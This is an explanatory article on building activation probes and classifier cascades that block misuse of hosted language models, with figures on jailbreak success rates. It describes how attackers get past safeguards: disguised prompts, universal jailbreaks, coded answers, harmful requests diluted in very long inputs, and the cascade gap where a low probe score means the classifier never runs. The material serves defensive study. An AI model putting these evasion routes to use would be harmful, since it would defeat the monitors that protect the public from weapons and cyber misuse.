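# Activation probes and classifiers as layered safeguards against AI misuse: building them and measuring how often they are bypassed

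## What the safeguard has to stop, and what it is made of

Hosted language models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions about chemistry, write software and find faults in code. People can also use these abilities to build weapons or break into networks, which developers call misuse. Developers work hardest to prevent misuse involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

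Developers first train the model to refuse such requests. They then add detectors around the model that can stop an answer it would otherwise have given. The newest safeguards pair an activation probe with an external classifier. The probe is a small classifier whose input is the numbers that the guarded model computes while it processes text. The external classifier is a separate language model that judges whether the text itself is harmful. The probe takes almost no compute to run and the external classifier takes a lot, which largely explains how engineers arrange them.

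### Why training a model to refuse is not enough

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It can disguise a request the model would otherwise refuse, and the disguise can be crude. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a plain-language account of its first detectors, includes odd capital letters and very long prompts among its examples.

Refusal training does surprisingly little to stop determined attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a random tenth of the prompts that human attackers had written during their tests against several versions of Claude. A version with no refusal training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Refusal training lowered that to about 14%. A detector on the user's input cut it to 2%, and a second detector on the model's output cut it to 0.5%.

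In a separate automated test, Anthropic found that 86% of jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude without detectors and 4.4% with them. The 14% and 86% figures differ because the two tests used different kinds of prompts. The researchers had filtered the automated set to keep only prompts that worked on an unrestricted model, whereas the human attackers had often reworded their questions so heavily that even an unrestricted model gave nothing harmful back. In both tests, refusal training stopped roughly one in seven or eight of the attacks that would have worked on an unrestricted model. These were deliberate attacks on 2024 models, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model refuses a blunt request. Still, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judged that current training techniques were not robust enough to rely on alone.

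Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most or all harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on these because the attacker might be a novice, who would need detailed help at many steps of a long technical process and could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. In their simple model, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the process has ten steps and every one needs a detailed answer, the attacker succeeds about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). A universal jailbreak raises that to near certainty. They offer the model only as an illustration, because real steps are not independent and a real attacker can ask again.

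### Scores and errors

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. These depend on context, so the activations at the word "bank" are different in "river bank" and "savings bank". A probe learns which patterns of activations tend to accompany harmful exchanges.

A spam filter illustrates the remaining terms. It gives each email a raw score, called the logit, which the sigmoid function converts into a probability. "Lunch on Thursday?" might get a logit of −4, which corresponds to about a 2% chance of spam, and "You have won a cruise" a logit of 3, or about 95%. The threshold is the logit above which the filter acts. With a threshold of 2, the filter would send the cruise email to the junk folder.

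If a spam filter flags an email from an aunt who really did win a cruise, that is a false positive, a harmless case wrongly flagged. A soberly worded forged invoice that reaches the inbox is a false negative, a harmful case the filter misses. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more forged invoices but also flags more harmless emails. Detectors for language models face the same trade-off, but nearly all of their traffic is harmless and a rare miss could matter a great deal.

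### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a student asks Claude which cleaning products must never be stored together. The question's route, as described below, combines the detectors that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with final steps from Anthropic's later models.

The question goes first to the model, which has had refusal training. The model would normally refuse a blunt request for a poison, but it starts to answer the student's question.

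Meanwhile the probe turns the activations from every exchange, harmless or not, into a running score. It doesn't need to process the text separately because the model has already computed the activations. A phrase about toxic fumes might raise the score, but nothing more happens unless the score crosses the threshold. If it does, the system passes the exchange to the external classifier, a step called escalation. The system has not refused the student anything at this point. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the step to calling over a manager.

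The external classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned, then scores the question and answer together. The system combines the classifier's logit with the probe's and blocks the exchange if the combined score is high. A warning about cupboards should get a low score, so the student gets the answer. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real Sonnet 4.5 traffic in shadow mode, where its decisions did not affect users. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, about 550 went to the second stage, and the system would have refused about 5.

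Blocks take different forms on different models. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with much stronger abilities in biology and cybersecurity, a blocked request usually goes to a weaker model instead of being refused. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Claude Opus 5. The block can come before the answer starts or partway through it. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger them.

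The fallback works because Opus 5, the weaker model, lacks Fable 5's level of biological ability, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains, and so helps a malicious user less even when it answers in full. Opus 5 also has its own safeguards. Some requests get no fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning on Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5.

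The last layer is slower and looks at activity across an account. Dozens of flagged questions about cleaning products in one evening, each worded a little differently, suggest that someone is looking for a gap in the safeguards, while a single one does not. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes investigating patterns of violations and taking further measures against accounts. It also describes a milder response, in which a flag adds instructions to the model's system prompt to steer the answer away from harm.

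Security engineers call this stacking of imperfect layers defence in depth, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the same term. Sharma and colleagues instead compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where something gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. This comparison slightly overstates the protection, because attackers look for places where the holes line up, and a disguise that fools one detector may well fool the next. Developers therefore need to measure how much a second detector adds.

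### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The 2025 system that Sharma and colleagues built used two external classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output, and no probe. The system's name came from how the researchers made the training data.

Anthropic began with a constitution, a set of written rules about what to permit and what to restrict. In its own example, the rules permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The permitted categories need as much care as the restricted ones, because without them a classifier tends to flag anything on the subject. For chemical weapons, the permitted categories included listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry.

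A language model without refusal training then wrote questions across all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model filtered out any refusals. The researchers expanded this material by translating it, paraphrasing it and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. To reduce false alarms, they added harmless queries from outside contractors. With this method, the developer can respond quickly to a new threat by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining.

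The input classifier checked the whole prompt before the model answered. Its training also covered users' attempts to set up a code with the model, since a detector that read only the output could miss a coded answer.

The output classifier had a harder job, because users expect to see an answer appear as the model writes it. It had to estimate at every token whether the complete answer would turn out harmful, with only the part so far to go on. During training, the researchers compared the label of the full answer with this prediction at each token $t$:

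$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s)$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit at token $t$ and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The first term is the score at the current token, and the second is the highest score so far. The second term matches real use, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer. But training on the maximum alone is unstable because only the highest-scoring token contributes to learning. So the researchers started with $\omega$ at 0 and raised it steadily to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

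The prototype held up well against human attackers, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. Its classifiers also took a lot of compute to run, because they were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded.

For the updated version, Anthropic expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds, varied the training data further and switched to a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. This version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the guarded model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase, 19 conversations, was too small for Anthropic to distinguish from chance.

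The 0.38 figure comes from a version that guarded only against chemical weapons, a condition that later summaries tend to omit. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the full CBRN rules, the false positive rate on harmless conversations was about 1.74%. Neither figure describes the prototype that human attackers spent months trying to break, so the strongest evidence of robustness and the best false positive figures come from different systems.

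### Why the cost led to probes

An extra 23.7% of compute is a heavy overhead when it applies to every request and almost every request is harmless. Shrinking the classifiers further was unattractive because Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers resist jailbreaks better. The 2025 design also had a weakness because it judged input and output separately. A classifier that judges both together fixed this, but Anthropic's first implementation needed about 50% more compute again.

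Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every interaction with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service, whereas a probe reuses activations that the guarded model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while one pass through even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. A developer can therefore run the probe on every exchange and reserve the more compute-intensive classifier for the few that look suspicious. However, a probe depends on the activations of one particular model, so a new model needs a new probe.

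Most of the public evidence on how well these safeguards work comes from two January 2026 papers, each written by the developer of the protected model. Constitutional Classifiers++ guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against CBRN misuse by evaluating the question and answer together. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini check only the input for cyberattack requests. Kramár and colleagues ran their experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google has since put into the public versions of Gemini. Cyberattack requests are hard to identify because attackers and defenders ask for nearly the same things. A question about how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax happened is ordinary homework for a security student, but it shares most of its vocabulary with a request for help with a new breach.

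Other safeguards have similar designs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a fast topic filter that triggers a more compute-intensive check when a conversation turns to biology. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was adding probes to flag cyber misuse in real time. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes the cyber safeguard on Claude Opus 5 as the same pairing of a probe and a language-model classifier, but a vendor's blog is weak evidence of how another company's system works.

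To build such a safeguard, the developer first trains the probe, joins it to the external classifier and sets the thresholds. The developer then tests the safeguard against stored attacks and against people, and uses the results to calculate how often attackers get through. This rate holds only for attackers with access and resources like those in the test. The work continues after release, as new jailbreaks appear and new models replace the one the probe was trained on.

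## Training a probe on the model's activations

To train a probe, a developer collects exchanges labelled harmful or harmless, runs each one through the guarded model, records the activations, and fits a small classifier that predicts the label from them. The fitting is close to logistic regression and takes little compute. It is harder to find labelled examples that teach the classifier to detect harm rather than something correlated with it, and to decide how to use the thousands of token scores that a single conversation produces.

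### Collecting the exchanges

Anthropic trains its probes on the same kind of synthetic exchanges as its external classifiers. For a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no labels with probabilities from a large external classifier, so a borderline exchange might get 0.6 instead of 1. The yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Using more than a quarter of the data did not improve the probe.

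The amount of data varies widely between projects. An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. Kramár and colleagues list only 3,175 examples for their Gemini probes: 1,928 short cyberattack requests, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 longer conversations that turn into attacks.

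Whatever the size, a probe learns anything that separates the harmful training examples from the harmless ones, and that may not be harm. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probe was a forerunner of the two companies' 2026 designs, but it had a broader target, any conversation that could have serious real-world consequences, including medical and financial advice. They asked GPT-4o to write the training examples, and its first attempts relied too heavily on telltale words. So they had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write messages about them, and they removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could classify correctly.

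The finished probe was still sometimes swayed by a single word. It rated a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but the rating dropped to low when the researchers deleted "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably, which suggests that developers should label some real traffic even when they have plenty of synthetic data.

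### Reading the activations

A large model has dozens of layers, and the developer has to choose which ones the probe reads. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They had tested probes on different layers and found that accuracy rose until about layer 30, then slowly fell. Kramár and colleagues also used a single layer, halfway through the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues joined the activations from every layer into one long list.

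The choice between using one layer and using every layer also affects how engineers handle the data. For a single layer, Kramár and colleagues recommend saving the activations to disk so that researchers can try many probe designs without rerunning the large model. Saving every layer makes the files several dozen times larger. Anthropic found that moving that much data out of the accelerator chips' memory took longer than recomputing it, so its engineers rerun the guarded model during training and fit several versions of the probe at once.

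### The linear probe and its cost

The simplest probe, and the one Anthropic uses, is linear. At token $t$ it calculates

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at that token, and $W$ is a list of weights, one for each activation. The product $W^\top\psi_t$ is the sum of each activation times its weight. Adding the constant $b$ gives the logit $z_t$, which the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns into $p_t$, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful given the text so far. Training sets the values of $W$ and $b$.

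Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 1 and a constant of −3. The logit would be 3 − 1 − 3 = −1, which corresponds to a probability of about 27%.

A real probe has far more weights but still needs little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token for a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They take the model to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, and the probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations. They estimate 8 billion operations per token for an external classifier, roughly 21,000 times as many, assuming two operations for each of its 4 billion parameters. McKenzie and colleagues report 62 layers of 5,376 activations for the same Gemma model, which would raise the probe's total to about 667,000 operations. The classifier would still need about 12,000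 times as many.

As a compromise between a probe and a separate classifier, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the guarded model as a detector and reused the layers beneath it. This detector added roughly one layer of compute and performed about as well as a separate classifier that used a quarter of the guarded model's compute. Their best probes added almost no compute, and their performance fell between that of classifiers using 2% and 9% of the guarded model's compute.

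### Scoring an answer before it is finished

Anthropic's probe runs while the model is still writing, and a single score above the threshold is enough to trigger the next step. One stray token can therefore set off a false alarm. To prevent this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average the logits over a sliding window of the last $M$ tokens during training:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

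They set $M$ to 16, but the table below uses a three-token window because it is easier to follow by hand. The table applies this window, and two versions of the moving average described beneath it, to six logits.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −3 | −2 | 3 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| Three-token mean | | | −0.67 | −0.33 | −0.67 | −2.33 |
| Moving average, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | −1.50 | −1.75 | 0.63 | −0.69 | −1.84 | −1.92 |
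| Moving average, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | −0.30 | −0.47 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.58 | −0.72 |

With a threshold of zero, an unsmoothed probe would trigger at the third token. A smoothed probe would let the answer continue, because the three-token mean never rises above zero. Smoothing would still let the probe trigger on sustained evidence, since logits of −3, −2, 1, 2, 1 and 2 never reach 3, but their three-token mean rises above zero at the fourth token.

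Once the probe is in use, Anthropic replaces the window with an exponential moving average. Each new average is $\alpha$ times the latest logit plus $(1-\alpha)$ times the previous average, so the system stores one number instead of the last 16 scores. The spike in the table still gets through the averaging when $\alpha$ is 0.5, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues chose for their earlier probes, but not when it is 0.1, the value in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), which compares several later probes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not give their value of $\alpha$.

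The labels cause a separate problem that smoothing doesn't fix. Each label covers a whole exchange and doesn't mark the token where an answer turns harmful. The simplest approach is to give every token the label of the whole text, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does. Suppose two exchanges open with the same page of school chemistry, then one continues into homework and the other into making a weapon. During training, every token on the shared page appears once with the label "harmless" and once with the label "harmful". The probe therefore does best by giving each of these tokens a 0.5 probability of being harmful, even though the page is harmless in both exchanges and should score close to zero.

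Anthropic's answer is to weight the tokens unequally when it calculates the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t \,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The label $y$ is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, which grows as the probe becomes more confidently wrong. The weights $w_t$ add up to 1 and are larger for tokens with higher smoothed logits. When the temperature $\tau$ is near zero, almost all the weight falls on the highest-scoring token, and when it is very large, every token counts equally. Anthropic sets $\tau$ to 1. The sums leave out the first few tokens because their windows are not yet full.

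For example, smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3 get weights of about 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. If the exchange is harmful, the low scores on its harmless opening add almost nothing to the loss. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all the weight falls on the false alarm, the score of 3, and training pushes that score down hard. A probe that calls everything harmless still incurs a large loss on harmful exchanges. If a harmful exchange scores −4 throughout, the weights are equal and still add up to 1, so the loss is about 4.

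McKenzie and colleagues had already used the same exponential weighting in their softmax probe, where they weighted the token scores to get one score for a finished text. Anthropic instead weights the penalties during training, so that the probe can give a useful score at every token.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 stored exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak earlier systems. They set each detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. A probe with neither smoothing nor weighting let through the most attacks. Adding either one let fewer through, and combining them worked best. The combination also outperformed the running-maximum loss that Anthropic had used for its 2025 output classifier. A window of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows performed worse.

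The probe also worked best when it read every layer, with about 1.4% of the stored attacks succeeding. It did nearly as well as an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The attackers had not developed their attacks against this probe, so 1.4% probably understates how often a determined person would get past it.

Smoothing also has little effect on a long discussion full of alarming terms, because averaging only offsets an odd token when the tokens around it are ordinary. In *Segment-Level Coherence*, most of the probes misclassified discussions of game strategy as real harmful intent because the two share so much vocabulary.

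### Turning token scores into one decision

The Gemini probes that Kramár and colleagues tested check the user's whole prompt rather than the model's answer, so each probe must produce one score for the entire text. There are several ways to compute that score, and the choice of method matters more than almost any other design decision.

A mean probe averages all the token scores. Most of the other designs in the study first pass the activations through a small neural network and then use several "heads", each with its own learned weights, to combine the results. For one head, $v_j$ is the harm score of token $j$, and $a_j$ is a second score for how much that token should count.

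| Probe | Score for the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j v_j$ |
| Attention | $\sum_j e^{a_j} v_j \big/ \sum_j e^{a_j}$ |
| MultiMax | $\max_j v_j$ |
| Rolling-window attention | the highest attention score from any run of 10 neighbouring tokens |

When averaging across tokens, an attention probe can give "launder" a lot of weight and "the" almost none. It can also weight the wrong words. In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, the word "jammer" got a high harm score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and rated the text low-stakes. Kramár and colleagues introduced MultiMax, which takes only the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up the heads' scores. Their rolling-window probe takes an attention-weighted average within each short stretch of text and keeps the highest.

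The differences grow with prompt length. Suppose a prompt contains ten neighbouring tokens that each have a harm score of 5, every other token scores −1, and an attention probe gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of an ordinary one. The scores would then be as follows.

| Prompt length in tokens | Mean | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.40 | 3.14 | 5 | 5 |
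| 1,000 | −0.94 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging over tokens obscures the harmful request even in a short prompt. Attention weighting works on longer prompts, but giving the harmful tokens 20 times the weight is not enough to offset a million ordinary tokens. Methods that take a maximum are unaffected by harmless text elsewhere in the prompt.

A probe that judges a prompt by its highest-scoring token is prone to false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million produced a very high score, and these errors were independent, a 900,000-token prompt would have about a 59% chance of containing at least one. Averaging scores over ten neighbouring tokens makes such errors rarer, because several tokens in a row have to score highly.

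Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in 2025 that the combining rule matters a lot. A linear probe trained on averaged activations performed worse than the smallest classifier they tried when they also averaged at test time. A probe trained the same way outperformed a classifier about three times as large as the smallest one when they instead took the highest value of a moving average.

No method is best on every task, though. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from attention, softmax and mean probes, and worse results from taking the maximum. Their texts were at most 4,000 tokens long, and whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found that reading only the last token beat both the mean and the maximum on texts of under about 500 tokens. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which looks for false statements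 in model answers, taking the maximum did best throughout. On one of the three models, its lead over the mean grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points as answers lengthened from about 240 to 920 tokens. This fits the arithmetic above, but the pattern is less clear on the other two models.

Kramár and colleagues show that attention can run efficiently while a model is writing, even though each new token changes every earlier token's share of the total weight. The system stores only the current average $A$ and the total weight so far. When a token with score $v$ arrives, the new average is $A + \beta(v - A)$, where $\beta$ is the new token's share of the updated total. The rolling-window version also stores the last ten tokens.

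### Very long inputs

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several software projects. Kramár and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on short prompts would still work on prompts that long. They placed cyberattack requests among large amounts of code. They also built similar prompts around harmless coding questions, and these prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

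| Probe | Attacks missed in long inputs | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling-window attention | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The mean probe missed nearly every attack in long inputs. The ordinary attention probe did little better, even though it had missed only about 10% of short attacks. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes trigger too often on long inputs, but in their own results this probe raised no false alarms and missed seven in eight attacks, which is the pattern expected from dilution.

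MultiMax and the moving average caught almost every attack but raised far too many false alarms. Other MultiMax versions were worse, including one with 20 heads that flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The researchers chose the rolling-window probe for further experiments because its overall error across short and long prompts was lower than that of the simpler designs, and the difference was statistically significant. A variant scored with the MultiMax rule had a slightly lower error, but they did not choose it because its error bars were far wider.

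The 3.03% miss rate probably represents seven misses out of 231 attacks, since the miss rates of the probes trained on short prompts all correspond to whole numbers out of 231. With so few misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%. The gap between 3% and 88% is too large to be due to chance.

These figures may understate how well linear probes can perform. When Kramár and colleagues repeated their comparison on public datasets, their linear probe did much worse than the ordinary logistic regression in earlier research. They attribute this to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. Even with better training, averaging over a million tokens would dilute the signal from a short request.

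These results are also weak evidence about Anthropic's probe, because Google's moving-average probe read one layer and was trained on plain averages, without Anthropic's smoothing or weighted loss. Anthropic cut its test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so its good results with a linear probe do not show how that probe would handle a million tokens.

Some language models prompted to act as classifiers also perform poorly on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55% of the long-context attacks, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6%. kNNGuard, which requires no training, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples. For long prompts, *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) recommends a separate collection of long examples, with activations sampled every 256 tokens.

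Training on long inputs is the direct solution. In Google's test, the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks fell from 87.88% to 1.34% once its training data included long inputs, but training cost 22 times as much. In a model with 8,192 activations per token in each layer, a million-token prompt produces more than 8 billion numbers from one layer, and a training set contains many prompts. The activations did not fit in the chips' memory, so the engineers had to build a system to keep moving them in and out. The rolling-window probe was nearly as accurate after training only on short prompts.

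A developer can tell the faults apart by looking at token scores and comparing error rates on short and long text. An isolated spike is one high score among low neighbours, and a little smoothing removes the alarm. With a diluted signal, the harmful passage still gets high token scores but the overall score falls below the threshold, so misses increase with length while false alarms stay low. With over-triggering, false alarms increase with length. MultiMax's false alarm rate rose from 0.3% on short harmless prompts to 7.76% on long ones, so a rate measured only on short traffic can mislead.

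### Choosing among probes

Training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed, so the same design and data can produce probes of different quality. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the probe that did best on validation data, a set of prompts separate from the training and test data.

Choosing the seed this way reduced the test error, a weighted mix of misses and false alarms, by a median of only 0.003 compared with a typical seed. Changing the design made a far bigger difference. With typical seeds, the linear mean probe had an error of 0.064 and the best design had 0.025. For one design, the seed that looked best on validation data did slightly worse on the test than a typical seed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a simpler approach with its attention probes, training three seeds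 and averaging their scores.

Google also used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the better ones, to search for probe designs. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 architectures and arrived at one similar to MultiMax, which it had not been shown.

The best design AlphaEvolve found performed about as well as the rolling-window probe. In simulated repeats of the whole selection process, each won about half the time. AlphaEvolve's search was helped somewhat by feedback that included long prompts. The rolling-window design is much easier to explain, and the test gives no reason to prefer the more complicated one.

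## Combining the probe with a classifier that reads the conversation

When a probe flags an exchange by mistake, an external classifier can correct the error. How well this works depends on what the classifier reads and how much weight each detector has in the final decision.

### Judging the question and answer together

Separate input and output classifiers, like Anthropic's 2025 pair, miss harm that is visible only when the question and answer are read together. For example, nobody can judge the answer "use the second one and keep the heat low" without knowing the question.

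Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the user's input while the model is still writing. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would, then scores the answer in batches of tokens, each in the context of the whole conversation. To save the compute needed to reprocess a long conversation for every batch, the system stores its earlier calculations and processes only the new tokens.

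The change needed no new training method because the researchers' ordinary input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, already worked well on whole exchanges. They dropped the output classifier, although a developer could keep one as an extra layer. In tests with human attackers, the exchange classifier had fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as the older pair of input and output classifiers. The two systems guarded different Claude models, but the researchers doubt that this affected the comparison much, because earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers.

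Compute rose by 50% because the old output classifier was smaller than Haiku, and a Haiku-sized model now had to process every answer as well as every prompt.

### Screening everything with a smaller model

Most of that compute went to obviously harmless exchanges, such as requests to shorten an email. A cascade avoids much of this waste by screening every exchange with a detector that uses little compute and passing only suspicious ones to a detector that uses more. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to Paul Viola and Michael Jones's 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that used little compute quickly rejected most of the negative examples.

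Both stages of Anthropic's first cascade were exchange classifiers, and neither used a probe. The first was an internal model about a third the size of the second, which was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. Exchanges flagged by the first stage went to the second without the user noticing, so the researchers could tolerate many false alarms from the first stage. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks saved from internal red teaming, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

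Suppose running the second-stage classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute. The first stage is a third of the size and runs on all traffic, so it takes a third of a unit. The second stage runs on a tenth of the traffic, so it takes a tenth of a unit. The total is about 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, which matches the share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

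The first stage had therefore come to account for 77% of the compute, even though it used less per exchange than the second stage. If the researchers had escalated nothing, they would have saved only the other 23%, so they needed a lighter first stage to reduce the total much further.

### Using the probe twice

The probe was an obvious replacement for the small language model that had been the first stage, because it adds almost no compute. It was also more accurate, letting fewer stored attacks through.

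Once the probe has escalated an exchange, the simplest design would discard its score and let the classifier decide. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues got better results by keeping the score and forming an ensemble, which combines several detectors' scores into one decision. Theirs is a weighted average of two logits:

$$z_{\text{ensemble}} = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The researchers compared pairs drawn from three detectors: the probe, the Haiku 4.5 classifier and the smaller classifier. They set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, as in their other probe tests. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either did alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped only a little, even though that pair uses more compute.

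The best weight for each pair was chosen on the same attacks used to report the results, which makes every ensemble look slightly better than it is. The effect is probably small for the best-performing pair, since equal weights worked nearly as well as the best ones.

The weights are only meaningful if the logits have similar ranges. If one detector's logits ran from −20 to 20 and the other's from −2 to 2, the first would determine the combined result in almost every case, even with equal weights.

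### The production rule

The system that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is both a cascade and an ensemble. In the month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. For those exchanges, the system calculates

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

and blocks the answer if the result is above a second threshold.

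Suppose a student asks which cleaning products must never be stored together, and the system uses these invented thresholds: it escalates when the probe's logit is above −1 and blocks when the final logit is above 0. The answer mentions toxic fumes, which raises the probe's logit to 1, so the system escalates the exchange. The external classifier gives the question and answer a logit of −4. The final logit is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−4) = −1.25, so the student gets the answer. A probe acting alone with a threshold of 0 would have blocked it.

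The same thresholds show how the rule handles attacks.

| Exchange | Probe logit | Classifier logit | Final logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning products | 1 | −4 | −1.25 | Allowed |
| Attack that the classifier scores too low | 3 | −1 | 1.20 | Blocked |
| Attack that the probe scores slightly too low | −0.6 | 4 | 1.47 | Blocked |
| Attack that the probe scores far too low | −2 | Never runs | None | Allowed |

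In the second and third rows, one detector corrects the other's mistake. In the last row, the system never ran the classifier, so it couldn't correct the probe's mistake. A classifier logit of 4 would have brought the final logit to 0.70, enough to block the attack.

The probe's logit can also outweigh the classifier's on a harmless exchange. If the probe's logit for the cleaning question had been 3.5, the final logit would have been about 0.13 and the student would not have received the answer. The second stage removes many of the probe's false alarms, but it may not remove those with high logits.

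### Where the compute savings came from

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the compute needed by four systems, taking their own version of the older pair of classifiers as 100%.

| System | Relative compute |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8% |
| Probe followed by the ensemble | 3.5% |

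The last figure, 3.5%, is a share of the compute the old safeguard used, not of the compute used to run Claude. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

Compute fell more than fortyfold from the exchange classifier to the final system, but much of that reduction did not come from probes. The cascade of two external classifiers had already cut compute by a factor of 5.4. According to the researchers, the updated second-stage classifier would have cut it threefold by itself, because it used a newer model and a more efficient inference pipeline. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade structure itself. The rough estimate above, 0.43 units instead of 1, implies a factor of 2.3, so this split is only approximate.

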